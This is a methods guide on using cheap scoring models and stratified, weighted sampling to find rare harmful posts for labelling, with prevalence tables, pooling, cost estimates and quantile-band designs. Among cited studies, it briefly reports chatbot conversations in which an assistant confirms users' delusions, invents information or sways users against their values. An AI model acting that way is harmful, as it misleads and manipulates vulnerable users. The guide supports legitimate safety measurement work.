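# Using a scoring model to find rare harmful content for annotation

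## Why random samples contain too little harmful content

Social networks, AI companies and researchers use classifiers to find harmful content such as hate speech, threats and encouragement of self-harm. A classifier is a program that learns to sort posts into categories from posts that are already labelled. People also use labelled posts to measure how much harmful content a platform carries and how often a finished classifier is right. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) counted 63 public training datasets for abusive language alone, all from 2016 to 2020.

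Labels are expensive to gather because harmful posts are rare. A post is positive if it belongs to the harmful category that the builder is looking for, and prevalence is the share of positives in a population. At a prevalence of 0.2%, 10,000 posts chosen at random contain about 20 positives, though chance can easily make that 12 or 28. Somebody also has to read the other 9,980 or so, which are harmless. At that rate, a training set with 1,000 positives would require reading about half a million posts, and careful projects pay three people to read each one.

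Dataset builders therefore seldom rely on a random draw alone. They run a cheap scoring model over the whole corpus to estimate how likely each post is to be harmful. They then give the labellers, who may be people or a stronger language model, an enriched sample in which high-scoring posts are heavily over-represented. This finds far more harmful posts for the same money, but the sample differs greatly from the corpus, and most of the difficulty lies in accounting for that afterwards.

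### Measured rates

Some of the best-documented public figures on the prevalence of hateful content come from Twitter, though they describe the site in 2023 and earlier. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 20,000 random tweets from a single day for each of eight languages and four countries, and three annotators read each sampled tweet. The hateful share was below 2% in all twelve samples, ranging from 1.7% in India to 0.2% in Kenya, where only 31 of the 20,000 tweets were hateful. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) labelled 29,999 random Nigerian tweets and found a little under 50 hateful ones.

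The categories that worry safety teams most are even rarer in chatbot traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues, who built OpenAI's moderation system, made an early measurement by sampling user prompts to OpenAI's models for *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives more recent estimates for ChatGPT. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Their categories include severe "reality distortion potential", which covers cases where the assistant confirms a user's delusions or makes up information. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives quarterly figures for Facebook and Instagram.

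| Content | Population and date | Prevalence | Positives expected in 10,000 random draws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Tweets, 21 September 2022, average of twelve samples | 0.7% | 70 | Tonneau and colleagues (HateDay) |
| Hate speech | Nigerian tweets, 2007–2023 | 0.16% | 16 | Tonneau and colleagues (NaijaHate) |
| Self-harm | Prompts to OpenAI models, published 2023 | 0.04% | 4 | Markov and colleagues |
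| Hate with threats | Prompts to OpenAI models, published 2023 | 0.017% | 1.7 | Markov and colleagues |
| Suicidal ideation or intent | ChatGPT messages, October 2025 | 0.05% | 5 | OpenAI |
| Possible psychosis or mania | ChatGPT messages, October 2025 | 0.01% | 1 | OpenAI |
| Severe reality distortion potential | Claude conversations, 12–19 December 2025 | 0.076% | 7.6 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Nudity and sexual activity | Facebook views, second quarter of 2026 | 0.07–0.08% | 7–8 | Meta |
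| Violent and graphic content | Facebook views, second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | 20–21 | Meta |

At a rate of 0.017%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has nearly one chance in five of containing no threatening hate. Narrower categories contain fewer positives. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had acted against their own values under the assistant's influence, and found them in 0.018% of conversations. *HateDay* applied a broad academic definition of hate. Using Twitter's own policy, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that a person who sees 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one roughly every two days and a violent hateful one about every three weeks. Good enforcement also leaves fewer positives in a random sample of the remaining content. Facebook's nudity figure was 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta credits the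 later fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

These percentages count different things. If 2 of a corpus's 1,000 posts are positive, and those two posts drew 50 of its 100,000 views, prevalence is 0.2% by posts and 0.05% by views. Facebook (2019) chose views because it reasoned that a violation matters in proportion to how often people see it, and compared the measure to the concentration of a pollutant in air. Counting users also changes the figure. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages but among 0.07% of users in a given week.

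Prevalence estimates depend as much on how reviewers label content as on the unit being counted. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, and the company attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. When positives are this rare, a small change in how reviewers interpret the rules can change the estimate by half.

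Some published rates are much higher, but they don't carry over to ordinary traffic on a mainstream service, and a builder who budgets around them will find less harmful content than planned. *ShareChat* (2025) reports toxic user text in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detector, but people chose to share these conversations publicly, and toxicity is a far broader category than threats or self-harm. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used set of a million chatbot conversations from 2023, comes from sites where visitors test and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) shows that such sessions prominently feature adversarial and explicit prompts. On Parler, a lightly moderated social network, *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) counts 3.7 million hateful messages among 110 million, about 3.4%,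 by matching against a word list.

### The five steps

The procedure is to score every post, divide the corpus by score, draw a sample, label it, and use the labels. A toy corpus of 100,000 posts, 200 of them harmful, shows how the steps fit together and what the main terms mean.

The scoring model rates all 100,000 posts. The builder then picks cut-offs, often at quantiles. A quantile is the score below which a given share of posts falls, so here 99,000 posts score below the 0.99 quantile and 1,000 score above it. Posts between two cut-offs form a score band. Suppose the top band of 1,000 posts holds 120 of the 200 positives. If the builder flagged that whole band as harmful, precision (the share of flagged posts that are positive) would be 12%, and recall (the share of all positives that are flagged) would be 60%.

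If the builder can afford 1,000 labels, they might randomly draw 500 of the 1,000 posts in the top band and 500 of the 99,000 below it. A post's inclusion probability is its chance of being drawn, which is 0.5 in the top band and 500/99,000, or about 0.005, in the rest. A sampled post's sampling weight is one divided by its inclusion probability. This weight is the number of corpus posts that the sampled post represents, which is 2 in the top band and 198 in the rest.

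Labellers can expect about 60 positives among the 500 high-scoring posts and, on average, 0.4 among the other 500. A plain random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Unweighted, 60 positives in 1,000 labels would suggest a prevalence of 6%, thirty times the true rate. The weights correct this. The top band contributes 60 × 2 = 120 positives and the rest contributes 0.4 × 198, or about 80, which gives the correct total of 200. The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be badly off, because the lower part of the sample will usually contain either no positives or one, giving a total of 120 or 318.

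Working systems vary these steps. Markov and colleagues scored a large random batch of OpenAI's traffic with their latest moderation model and sent labellers three groups of prompts: some chosen at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least sure. They then retrained the model and repeated the search. This procedure, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that doesn't use score bands. Instead, each item's chance of selection rises smoothly with its views and its score. Over a year of daily runs, the share of positives in the samples was 6 to 11 times what sampling by views alone would have given.

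Sharma and colleagues used a stricter filter on Claude's traffic. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated only what was left. The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the patterns they were looking for. The conversations it missed had zero probability of being rated, so weighting can't correct for their absence, because each weight is one divided by that probability.

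Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest put the cost of a thousand language-model labels about 95% below that of human review. They use the saving to collect 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, but they still weight their samples by model score because harmful content is so rare. At a prevalence of 0.017%, finding a thousand positives would require labeling nearly six million random items. User reports are not an adequate substitute, because people under-report many harms, and at Pinterest prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

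The scoring model's flags can't replace human labels either. A very good model might catch 99% of positives and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless posts. In 10,000 posts at a prevalence of 0.2%, it would flag about 20 positives and 100 harmless posts, so five flags in six would be wrong. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The scores are good enough for choosing which posts to review, but people still have to label them.

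### What the labels are for

The right sample depends on how the builder will use it. To measure prevalence, the builder needs every post in the population to have a known, nonzero probability of selection, including those the scoring model ranks lowest. Having many positives helps only if each has its sampling weight. If the builder is measuring prevalence by views, it also makes sense to give widely seen posts a higher chance of selection, since each one affects the estimate more.

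To train a classifier, a builder needs many varied examples of harmful content, as well as near misses, which are harmless or merely rude posts that resemble harmful ones. Near misses are plentiful. In HateDay, offensive tweets that attacked no group outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. A builder can assemble a useful training set from keyword searches, posts that a model scored highly, and old datasets without knowing each post's chance of being selected, but a set built this way can't be used to estimate prevalence.

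Test posts should match the traffic the classifier will run on, and none of them should have been used to train it. In the Nigerian project, Tonneau and colleagues first split off two separate random pools of 100 million tweets, one for training and one for evaluation. They labelled about 4,000 tweets from the training pool, found with keywords and a scoring model, and more than 1,000 were hateful. They also labelled 29,999 random tweets from the evaluation pool, of which about fifty were hateful. More than four-fifths of their labels went into this random test, but they had good reason to include it, because classifiers that did well on enriched samples did far worse on the random one.

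OpenAI tests its models partly on conversations it picks for their difficulty, because hard cases show progress more clearly than typical ones. It warns that error rates on these sets do not represent average production traffic.

One labelled collection can serve more than one purpose if the builder records how each post was selected. The simplest safeguard is to give the same labellers a random sample of the corpus alongside the enriched part. Markov and colleagues kept a random stream in their selection so that some of their data would still reflect the traffic. The random sample will contain few positives, but its positives and negatives will appear in roughly the same proportions as in the corpus.

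### Finding positives and copying them

The word "oversampling" has two meanings. In the procedure above, it means drawing more heavily from the high-scoring posts when selecting what to label, so labellers see harmful posts that nobody had labelled before. In machine-learning practice, it often means copying the labelled positives in a finished training set until they make up a larger share of the rows.

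Copying the harmful posts in a sample adds no information about what harmful posts look like. Repeating twenty posts fifty times makes 1,000 rows, but the classifier still trains on only twenty distinct posts, with the same insults aimed at the same targets. Copying does make each mistake on those posts count more during training, which can be useful in itself. It doesn't improve an estimate of prevalence, and it can make a test less reliable. If the builder copies the posts before splitting the data, the same post ends up in both the training and test sets, and memorizing it raises the classifier's score.

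Markov and colleagues had so few examples of self-harm at the outset that they prompted GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to write some. Synthetic examples improved the classifier for rare categories, although adding large amounts of noisy synthetic data later made it worse. Because a generated post was never in the corpus, it has no inclusion probability and doesn't represent any real posts, so it can't help measure how common the harm is.

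## Choosing the model that scores the corpus

A scoring model must rank a useful share of the harmful posts near the top and use little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. It can do this without classifying posts well. False alarms waste labelling money, but the builder can count them. Misses are harder to notice because nobody reads the low-scoring posts.

### Word lists and sentiment

The simplest scoring model is a word list. A post scores 1 if it contains a listed slur or swear word and 0 if it doesn't. This takes almost no computation, but it mostly finds rudeness. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier set of about 25,000 tweets that all contained terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Labellers called 77% of them offensive and only 6% hateful.

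A list also misses hateful posts that use none of its words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) compared 946 labelled tweets with two public word lists. The lists matched 119 of the 134 hateful tweets and 518 of the 812 others, which gives a recall of 89% and a precision of 19%. The recall is probably an overestimate, because models had already picked those tweets out of a much larger corpus, and most of the models had been trained on data that other researchers collected by keyword.

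Founta and colleagues combined a word list with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text's wording is. They began with 32 million tweets, all those in Twitter's public 1% stream from 30 March to 9 April 2017. They removed spam, retweets, tweets in other languages and tweets with hardly any text. From the rest, they built a "boosted" pool of tweets with a strongly negative sentiment score (below −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1) and at least one word from two dictionaries of offensive terms. They drew 12.5% of their final dataset of 80,000 tweets from this pool and 87.5% at random.

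To measure the boost's effect, they compared 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones. They report figures of about 35% for abusive tweets in the boosted sample and about 4% for abusive or hateful tweets in the random sample. These percentages fit the totals for the full dataset only if they are shares of all 20,000 tweets, which would mean that about 70% of the boosted tweets were abusive and about 8% of the random ones were abusive or hateful. On either reading, the boosted sample's percentage is roughly nine times the random sample's.

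The rule still misses hateful posts that use calm or cheerful language or avoid the listed words. The large random part of the dataset can include those posts. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) describes a similar design with better record-keeping. Its researchers drew 500 tweets that a simple classifier and a sentiment tool had both flagged, drew 500 more from the rest, and kept the sampling weights.

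### Classifiers trained on a small or borrowed set

A builder who has some labelled posts can train a classifier and use it to rank the rest. The result depends heavily on where those first posts came from. *HSD Shared Task in VLSP Campaign 2019* (Vu, Vu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers of a research competition collected hateful Vietnamese posts and comments from Facebook. They used obscene keywords to find 200 items, had people label them, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier then scored the whole corpus for the categories hateful, offensive and clean. The organisers took the top-scoring items in each category until they had 25,431, giving priority to the hateful and offensive categories up to about 9,000 items each.

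Labellers found far fewer harmful items than that plan allowed for. *Hate Speech Detection on Vietnamese Social Media Text using the Bidirectional-LSTM Model* (2019) reports 709 hateful items (3.5%) and 1,022 offensive ones (5%) in the training portion of 20,345 items. The organisers don't report labelling a random sample, so we can't tell how much the classifier improved on chance. *VAIS Hate Speech Detection System* (2019), from one of the competing teams, notes that the slang word "vl" was so common in clean items that the team's own model associated it with clean posts. This may be because the scoring model favoured posts with vulgar slang, a pattern it could easily have learned from a seed set gathered with obscene keywords.

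Older datasets can replace a seed set. In *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020) trained a support vector machine, a simple and fast classifier, on labelled tweets from earlier competitions. They aimed for a weak model with an F1 of about 0.5 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1) because they wanted the selection to rely less on anyone's list of hateful terms. Labellers then received everything the model flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest.

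The models flagged about 24% of Hindi tweets, 7% of English tweets and just over 1% of German tweets. The team had to search a whole month of German tweets to find enough, compared with three days for each of the other two languages. Each language had its own model and its own training data, so the gap is weak evidence of who posts more hate.

Half of the English training set was hateful, offensive or profane, but 1,377 of those 1,856 tweets were merely profane. Only 158 were hateful, about 4% of the whole set. The model had learned a broad idea of offensive language from the earlier datasets, and swearing is the most common kind. A builder looking for threats should train the scoring model on threats, with angry but harmless posts as the contrast, even if that means starting with fewer examples.

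### Ready-made toxicity services

For most of the past decade, researchers who didn't want to train a model used Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that returned a toxicity score for any short text. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day, so a new project should choose something else. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and larger quotas in February, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

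Perspective's faults still matter because its replacements share several of them. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. Some of the problems it describes matter little for choosing posts to label. For example, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 never meant an 80% chance of harm. A builder who only ranks posts and divides the ranking at quantiles can ignore this.

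Other faults change which posts get selected. The service processed only the first 501 characters of a post, so a threat after that point had no effect on the score. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so one cut-off for both languages would have missed the Hindi insult. Jigsaw also retrained the model without telling users which version they were getting. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. If the model changes partway through scoring a corpus, the same cut-off selects different kinds of post before and after.

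Perspective's toxicity score also didn't measure what many projects needed. Jigsaw defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. That covers much more than hate speech but leaves out politely worded hate. Even so, HateDay found that Perspective did better than academic hate-speech models on real traffic, though all of them did badly.

Hartmann and colleagues looked at four possible replacements:

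- Detoxify is a free, open model trained on Jigsaw's public data. It covers seven languages against Perspective's eighteen, and its own documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
- OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and covers thirteen fixed categories. Users call it by a general name, and OpenAI can change the model behind that name.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights. The builder writes the definition of harm into the prompt, so the model can look for the category that the project needs.

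None of the four met the paper's standards for both versioning and a clearly stated scope. For now, the paper recommends downloadable models with a fixed version. These suit this job well because the builder can save the weights and the prompt, so anyone can reproduce the scores later. Some ordinary users are moving to general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a user asks whether to switch to one after the shutdown and is told yes.

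### Pooling several models

Every scoring model so far has its own blind spots. Rahman and colleagues tried to reduce them by combining many models, a technique called pooling that search-engine researchers have long used to decide which documents people should judge. They worked in five steps:

1. They collected a random sample of tweets from May and June 2017. They dropped retweets, duplicates, tweets with links, and any tweet that two language detectors didn't both identify as English. This left about 13.6 million.
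2. They chose five types of model. Logistic regression and naive Bayes work from word and phrase counts. An LSTM and a BiLSTM are neural networks that process a text in order. BERT is a larger network that Google had already trained on general text.
3. They trained each type on each of five existing datasets, by Waseem and Hovy (2016), Davidson and colleagues (2017), Golbeck and colleagues (2017), Basile and colleagues (2019) and Grimminger and Klinger (2021). This produced 25 models.
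4. All 25 models scored the corpus. A tweet entered the pool if any one of them gave it a score at or above a threshold. The paper doesn't state the threshold.
5. They drew tweets from the pool at random, without regard to how high the scores were, and paid three people to label each one.

The team drew tweets at random in the last step because they found fewer kinds of hate when they labelled only the top-ranked tweets. A lower threshold lets in more variety but also more harmless tweets.

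They labelled 9,667 tweets for $4,930, or 51 cents each. About half came from pilot rounds, and the team analysed only the 4,999 labelled under the final instructions. They compared this final set with earlier datasets on the share of hateful tweets and on "relative coverage", which is meant to show how much of the hate contains no word from a standard list.

| Dataset | Tweets | How the tweets were chosen | Hateful | Relative coverage |
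|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimminger and Klinger | 2,999 | Keywords | 11.7% | 0% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 | Keywords | 31% | 0% |
| Golbeck and colleagues | 19,838 | Keywords | 15% | 0% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,783 | Keywords | 5.8% | 0% |
| Founta and colleagues | 91,951 | Keywords and random | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 4,999 | Pooling | 14.1% | 14.6% |

The paper defines relative coverage in two ways. The text describes it as the percentage of hateful posts that contain no known hate word, but the printed formula divides the number of those posts by the number of hateful posts that do contain one. The team appears to have used the formula. After they removed 274 tweets with inconsistent answers, 4,725 remained, of which 14.12%, or 667, were hateful. If 85 of these had no known hate word and 582 had one, the formula gives the reported 14.60%, whereas no whole number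 divided by 667 does. The share described in the text would then be 85/667, or 12.7%. The same conversion lowers the figure for Founta and colleagues from 10.4% to 9.4%, so pooling still has higher relative coverage, but by a smaller margin.

Neither version measures recall. Relative coverage counts only the hateful tweets that labellers found, not those they missed among the 13.6 million. The zeros in the table follow from the definition, since the calculation assumes that a keyword dataset contains only tweets with listed words. The shares of hateful tweets are also hard to compare. Founta and colleagues drew most of their tweets at random and had a separate label for abuse. In Waseem and Hovy's set, a single user wrote 96% of the racist tweets.

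Limits in the models' training data also carry over to the pool. The table lists four of the five training sets as keyword collections, and some are narrow: one is about the 2020 US election, and the sexist posts in another come from discussions of sport. Tweets that all 25 models scored below the threshold could not be selected. The team trained a new BERT model on most of the pooled tweets and tested it on the rest. The new model found 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a listed word but only 4 of the 15 that didn't, so a classifier trained on the pool can miss the same kinds of tweets as the filter. The method also needs earlier datasets in the right language. Where none exist, Rahman and colleagues suggest active learning, which found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labels in a simulation on the same data.

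Anyone copying this method would be safer taking the same top share of tweets from each model than using one shared threshold. A score of 0.7 from naive Bayes doesn't mean the same thing as 0.7 from BERT, so with a shared threshold, one overconfident model can fill most of the pool with its mistakes. If each of 25 models contributes its top 1%, the pool will hold between 1% of the corpus, if they all pick the same tweets, and 25%, if their picks never overlap. The amount of overlap also shows how much variety the extra models add.

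### A small language model as a screener

Language models can search for categories that have no word list or earlier dataset. For example, no keyword identifies a conversation in which an assistant encourages someone's delusions. In the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues, which looked for such conversations, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, selected the conversations for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 to rate.

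The team tested this screener by running both it and the larger model on 5,000 conversations. The screener excluded 78.4% of them, including 12.07% of those that the larger model rated as moderate or severe on at least one of the patterns under study. The remaining 21.6% contained about 88% of these relevant cases, so they were about four times as common there as in the full sample. The screener lost mild cases more often than serious ones.

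The 5,000 test conversations came from feedback data, meaning that users had chosen to rate them. In the study itself, the screener passed only 7.35% of randomly sampled conversations (110,233 of 1,499,397), about a third of the rate in the test. The two populations clearly differ, so the 12% loss may not carry over to the study. People who rate a conversation may have longer or more emotional exchanges than people who don't, and a screener could recognise those more easily. Feedback data was still a practical choice, since 5,000 random conversations would have contained only about four cases of severe reality distortion.

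The test also treats the larger model's ratings as correct, so the 12% doesn't include cases that both models miss. In a separate check on 50 conversations, the larger model's ratings matched a human labeller's exactly 74% of the time and were within one severity level 96% of the time.

### What it costs to score 40 million posts

The estimates here use round figures, which a builder should replace with current quotes because prices for computing and language models change quickly. They assume that a classifier the size of BERT handles 1,000 short posts a second on a graphics processor rented at $2 an hour. Language model providers charge by the token, which is a word fragment. The estimates assume that a language model reads 400 tokens per post, 350 for the instructions and 50 for the post itself, and writes 5 tokens in reply.

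| Scoring method | Work for 40 million posts | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BERT-sized classifier | 11 hours | $2 an hour | $22 |
| 25 classifiers, all as slow as BERT | 278 hours | $2 an hour | $556 |
| Cheap language model | 16 billion tokens read, 200 million written | $0.10 and $0.40 per million | $1,680 |
| Dearer language model | 16 billion tokens read, 200 million written | $1 and $5 per million | $17,000 |

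For comparison, labeling all 40 million posts by hand would cost about $20 million at the 51 cents per post that Rahman and colleagues paid. A word list costs almost nothing. Perspective, a free online service, took about a tenth of a second per request, so 40 million requests sent one after another would take 46 days.

Whether a language model is worth the extra money depends on what the labels cost. Suppose the builder buys 10,000 human labels for $5,100, and 12% of the posts the small classifier selects are positive, which gives 1,200 positives. If a language model doubled the share to 24%, the same number of labels would give 2,400. Getting the additional 1,200 with the small classifier would take another $5,100 of labelling, so only the cheaper language model would be worth the extra money. If a language model also does the labelling, at the 95% saving that Dobi and colleagues reported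 from Pinterest, another 10,000 labels cost about $255, so it is cheaper to keep the small classifier and label more posts.

Builders can also combine the two. The small classifier scores all 40 million posts, and the language model rescores only the top 5%, which costs $84 or $850 at the prices above. The other 95% keep their first score and can still be drawn. The small classifier's misses still matter most, because the language model doesn't rescore positives ranked below the top 5%.

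Most of the language model's bill in this example comes from repeating the instructions with every post. Putting ten posts in each request cuts the input from 400 tokens per post to 85. The builder should first check on a few thousand posts that the scores stay the same, because the other posts in a request might influence a post's score.

### Checks before using the scores

A few checks on the finished scores can prevent mistakes that are expensive to fix after labelling, and the first is to look for ties. A word list produces only two values, and a language model asked for a number from 0 to 100 may use only a handful of round ones. If the builder wants the top 400,000 posts and two million share the highest score, the order of the file may determine which ones are selected, and files are often sorted by date or user. Saving scores without rounding can reduce ties, as can using the probability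 that the language model assigns to answering "yes" instead of a number it writes out. The builder should put any remaining ties in random order.

Next, the builder should count how many posts in each language score above the cut-off. Gaps like the one between Hindi and German at HASOC are usually due more to the model than to the users. Setting a separate cut-off for each language, at the same quantile, keeps one language from crowding out the others. This doesn't help if the model can't process a language at all, so someone who speaks the language should check a few dozen high-scoring posts. Posts that mix languages should be checked separately, because a filter like the one Rahman and colleagues used, which keeps a post only if two detectors both classify it as English, may remove many of them.

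Some posts will have no score. A request may time out, a post may contain only an image, or a language model may refuse to rate a post because it is too disturbing. Refusals are the most worrying, since they can remove the very posts that the project is looking for. If the software records missing scores as zero, these posts will rank last. The builder should instead put them in a separate group and have labellers review a sample. If a post exceeds the model's length limit, the builder can split it into pieces and keep the highest score.

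The most important check is to label a random sample of the posts that the model rejected, because nothing else shows what it missed in the actual corpus. The sample has to be fairly large, because even when a random sample of *n* posts contains no positives, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose the model passes 400,000 of 40 million posts, and 48,000 of those (12%) are positive. If labellers read 1,000 of the rejected posts and find no positives, up to 0.3% of the 39.6 million rejected posts could still be positive. That would be about 119,000 missed positives, and the model's recall would be only 29%. If they read 10,000 and find none, the limit falls to about 12,000 missed positives, and recall is at least 80%.

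## Dividing posts by score and drawing the sample

Once every post has a score, the builder must decide where to divide the ranking and how many posts to label from each part. These choices determine how many harmful posts the labellers see and whether anyone can use the labelled posts to make estimates about the whole corpus.

### Equal-width and quantile bands

The obvious way to form score bands is to cut the scale into equal steps, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Uli Dataset* to collect gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. They had gathered 1.3 million tweets by searching for slurs, following accounts known for abuse and collecting replies to prominent women. They averaged several classifiers' scores for each tweet and divided the averages into ten bands. For English and Hindi, they drew 1,000 tweets from each of the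 four middle bands, 400 from each of the two end bands and 800 from each of the other four, for a total of 8,000 per language.

They favoured the middle of the score range partly because they wanted posts that the classifiers disagreed about. An average near 0.5 is only a rough guide to disagreement, since every classifier can have given the post about 0.5. A builder can measure disagreement directly as the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

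The Tamil tweets didn't fill ten score bands, so the team used two instead, above and below 0.5, and drew 4,000 tweets from each. This often happens with equal-width bands because scores tend to bunch together, leaving some bands nearly empty. If the builder wants the same number of posts from every group, the smallest group limits the whole sample. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) divided a dataset into three groups by human ratings of empathy, and this limit reduced its sample to 764 items.

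Equal-width bands also depend on how a model spreads its scores. If a new version squares the old scores, every post keeps its rank, but a post that scored 0.9 now scores 0.81 and drops out of the top band.

Quantile bands avoid both problems because they depend only on the ranking. The top 1% of posts is the same group before and after the squaring, and the builder knows in advance roughly how many posts it contains. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) compared the two kinds of band in a simulation using 1.7 million news-site comments that already had toxicity labels. The simulation revealed a comment's label only when the sampling procedure drew that comment. After a keyword filter had removed some of the toxic comments, 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic.

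Quantile bands did better than equal-width ones. A random sample needed 2,247 labels to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value. Eight quantile bands needed about 940 when a fine-tuned language model supplied the scores and the team used a small first round of labels to decide how many more to take from each band. With ideal cut-offs and an ideal division of labels, 353 were enough, but the team could work out that design only because they had every label.

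### Narrow bands at the top

Wei and colleagues put the same number of comments in each quantile band. That can help with measuring a category, but if the builder also labels the same number from each band, every post is equally likely to be chosen. The sample will then contain, on average, no more positives than a random sample of the same size.

In a hypothetical corpus of 40 million posts, 80,000 are positive. Eight equal bands would hold 5 million posts each. Even if the top band contained all 80,000 positives, only 1.6% of its posts would be positive, so labeling 1,250 of them would find about 20 positives. Labeling a random sample of 10,000 posts from the whole corpus would also find about 20.

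The bands therefore need to be much narrower at the top. In the table below, the builder cuts the same corpus at the 0.999, 0.99 and 0.9 score quantiles and labels 2,500 posts from each band. Each band is nine or ten times as large as the one above it.

| Band | Posts | Positives | Share positive | Positives expected in 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 1,250 |
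| Next 0.9% | 360,000 | 36,000 | 10% | 250 |
| Next 9% | 3,600,000 | 18,000 | 0.5% | 12.5 |
| Bottom 90% | 36,000,000 | 6,000 | 0.017% | 0.4 |
| Whole corpus | 40,000,000 | 80,000 | 0.2% | 1,513 |

The same 10,000 labels now yield about 1,513 positives instead of 20, and more than four-fifths of those positives come from the top 0.1%. If the builder had made the top 1% a single band, 14% of its posts would have been positive, and 2,500 labels there would have yielded 350 positives.

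A rarer category needs a narrower top band. Markov and colleagues found a rate of 0.017% for threatening hate. At that rate, a corpus of 40 million posts would hold 6,800 positives. Even with a perfect scoring model, only 17% of the posts in the top 0.1% would be positive, so it would make sense to add a band for the top 0.01%, which is 4,000 posts. But each band must hold at least as many posts as the builder wants to label from it.

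### Estimating the cut-offs from a random subset

A computer can sort 40 million scores quickly, so at this size the builder can use exact quantiles. With billions of posts spread over many machines, or a stream that is still coming in, it is easier to estimate the cut-offs first:

1. Draw a million posts at random from the whole corpus and score them.
2. Sort the scores from high to low. The 1,000th score estimates the 0.999 quantile, the 10,000th the 0.99 quantile and the 100,000th the 0.9 quantile.
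3. Fix these cut-offs, score the rest of the corpus, and count how many posts fall into each band.

The top cut-off is the least certain because it is estimated from the fewest posts. With a subset of a million posts, 1,000 lie above it, and the top band of the full corpus will usually hold between about 37,600 and 42,500 posts instead of exactly 40,000. With a subset of 10,000, only ten lie above it, and the band could hold from about 19,000 to 68,000.

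An imprecise cut-off doesn't bias the results as long as the builder calculates the sampling weights from the number of posts counted in each band, not the number planned. But the subset needs to be random, because the first million posts in a file may all come from the same week, and posts from a week with an election or a terrorist attack can have unusually high scores.

The builder can give every post a random number between 0 and 1 and take the 2,500 posts with the lowest numbers in each band. This works on a stream, since the program only has to store the 2,500 lowest so far in each band. If more money becomes available later, the builder can add the posts with the next-lowest numbers and keep those already drawn.

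### Top scores, a threshold or every band

Instead of drawing from every band, many builders label only the highest-scoring posts, and others draw at random from all posts above a threshold. The table compares the three methods on the invented corpus, with 10,000 labels each.

| Method | Positives expected | Share of the corpus's positives that could be drawn |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 highest scores | 5,000 to 10,000 | 6–12.5% |
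| Random draw from the top 1% | 1,400 | 70% |
| 2,500 from each of four bands | 1,513 | 100% |

The first row assumes that the scores still rank posts at least as well as chance within the top band. Taking the highest-scoring posts finds by far the most positives, but they are the ones the scoring model already recognises best. These positives lack variety, so Rahman and colleagues instead drew at random from the posts above a threshold.

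Both of these methods give posts below the cutoff no chance of selection. In the example, a threshold at the top 1% would exclude 24,000 positives. Drawing from every band even finds slightly more positives than the threshold does, because it takes a quarter of its labels from the 40,000 posts richest in positives instead of spreading them evenly over 400,000. However, the 5,000 labels it uses in the lower two bands yield only about 13 positives in total.

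Those 13 posts are more useful than their number suggests because they are the only examples of harmful posts that the scoring model ranked low. A builder who only needs training data might cut the bottom band to a few hundred labels, but with no labels there, they would have no basis for any claim about 90% of the corpus.

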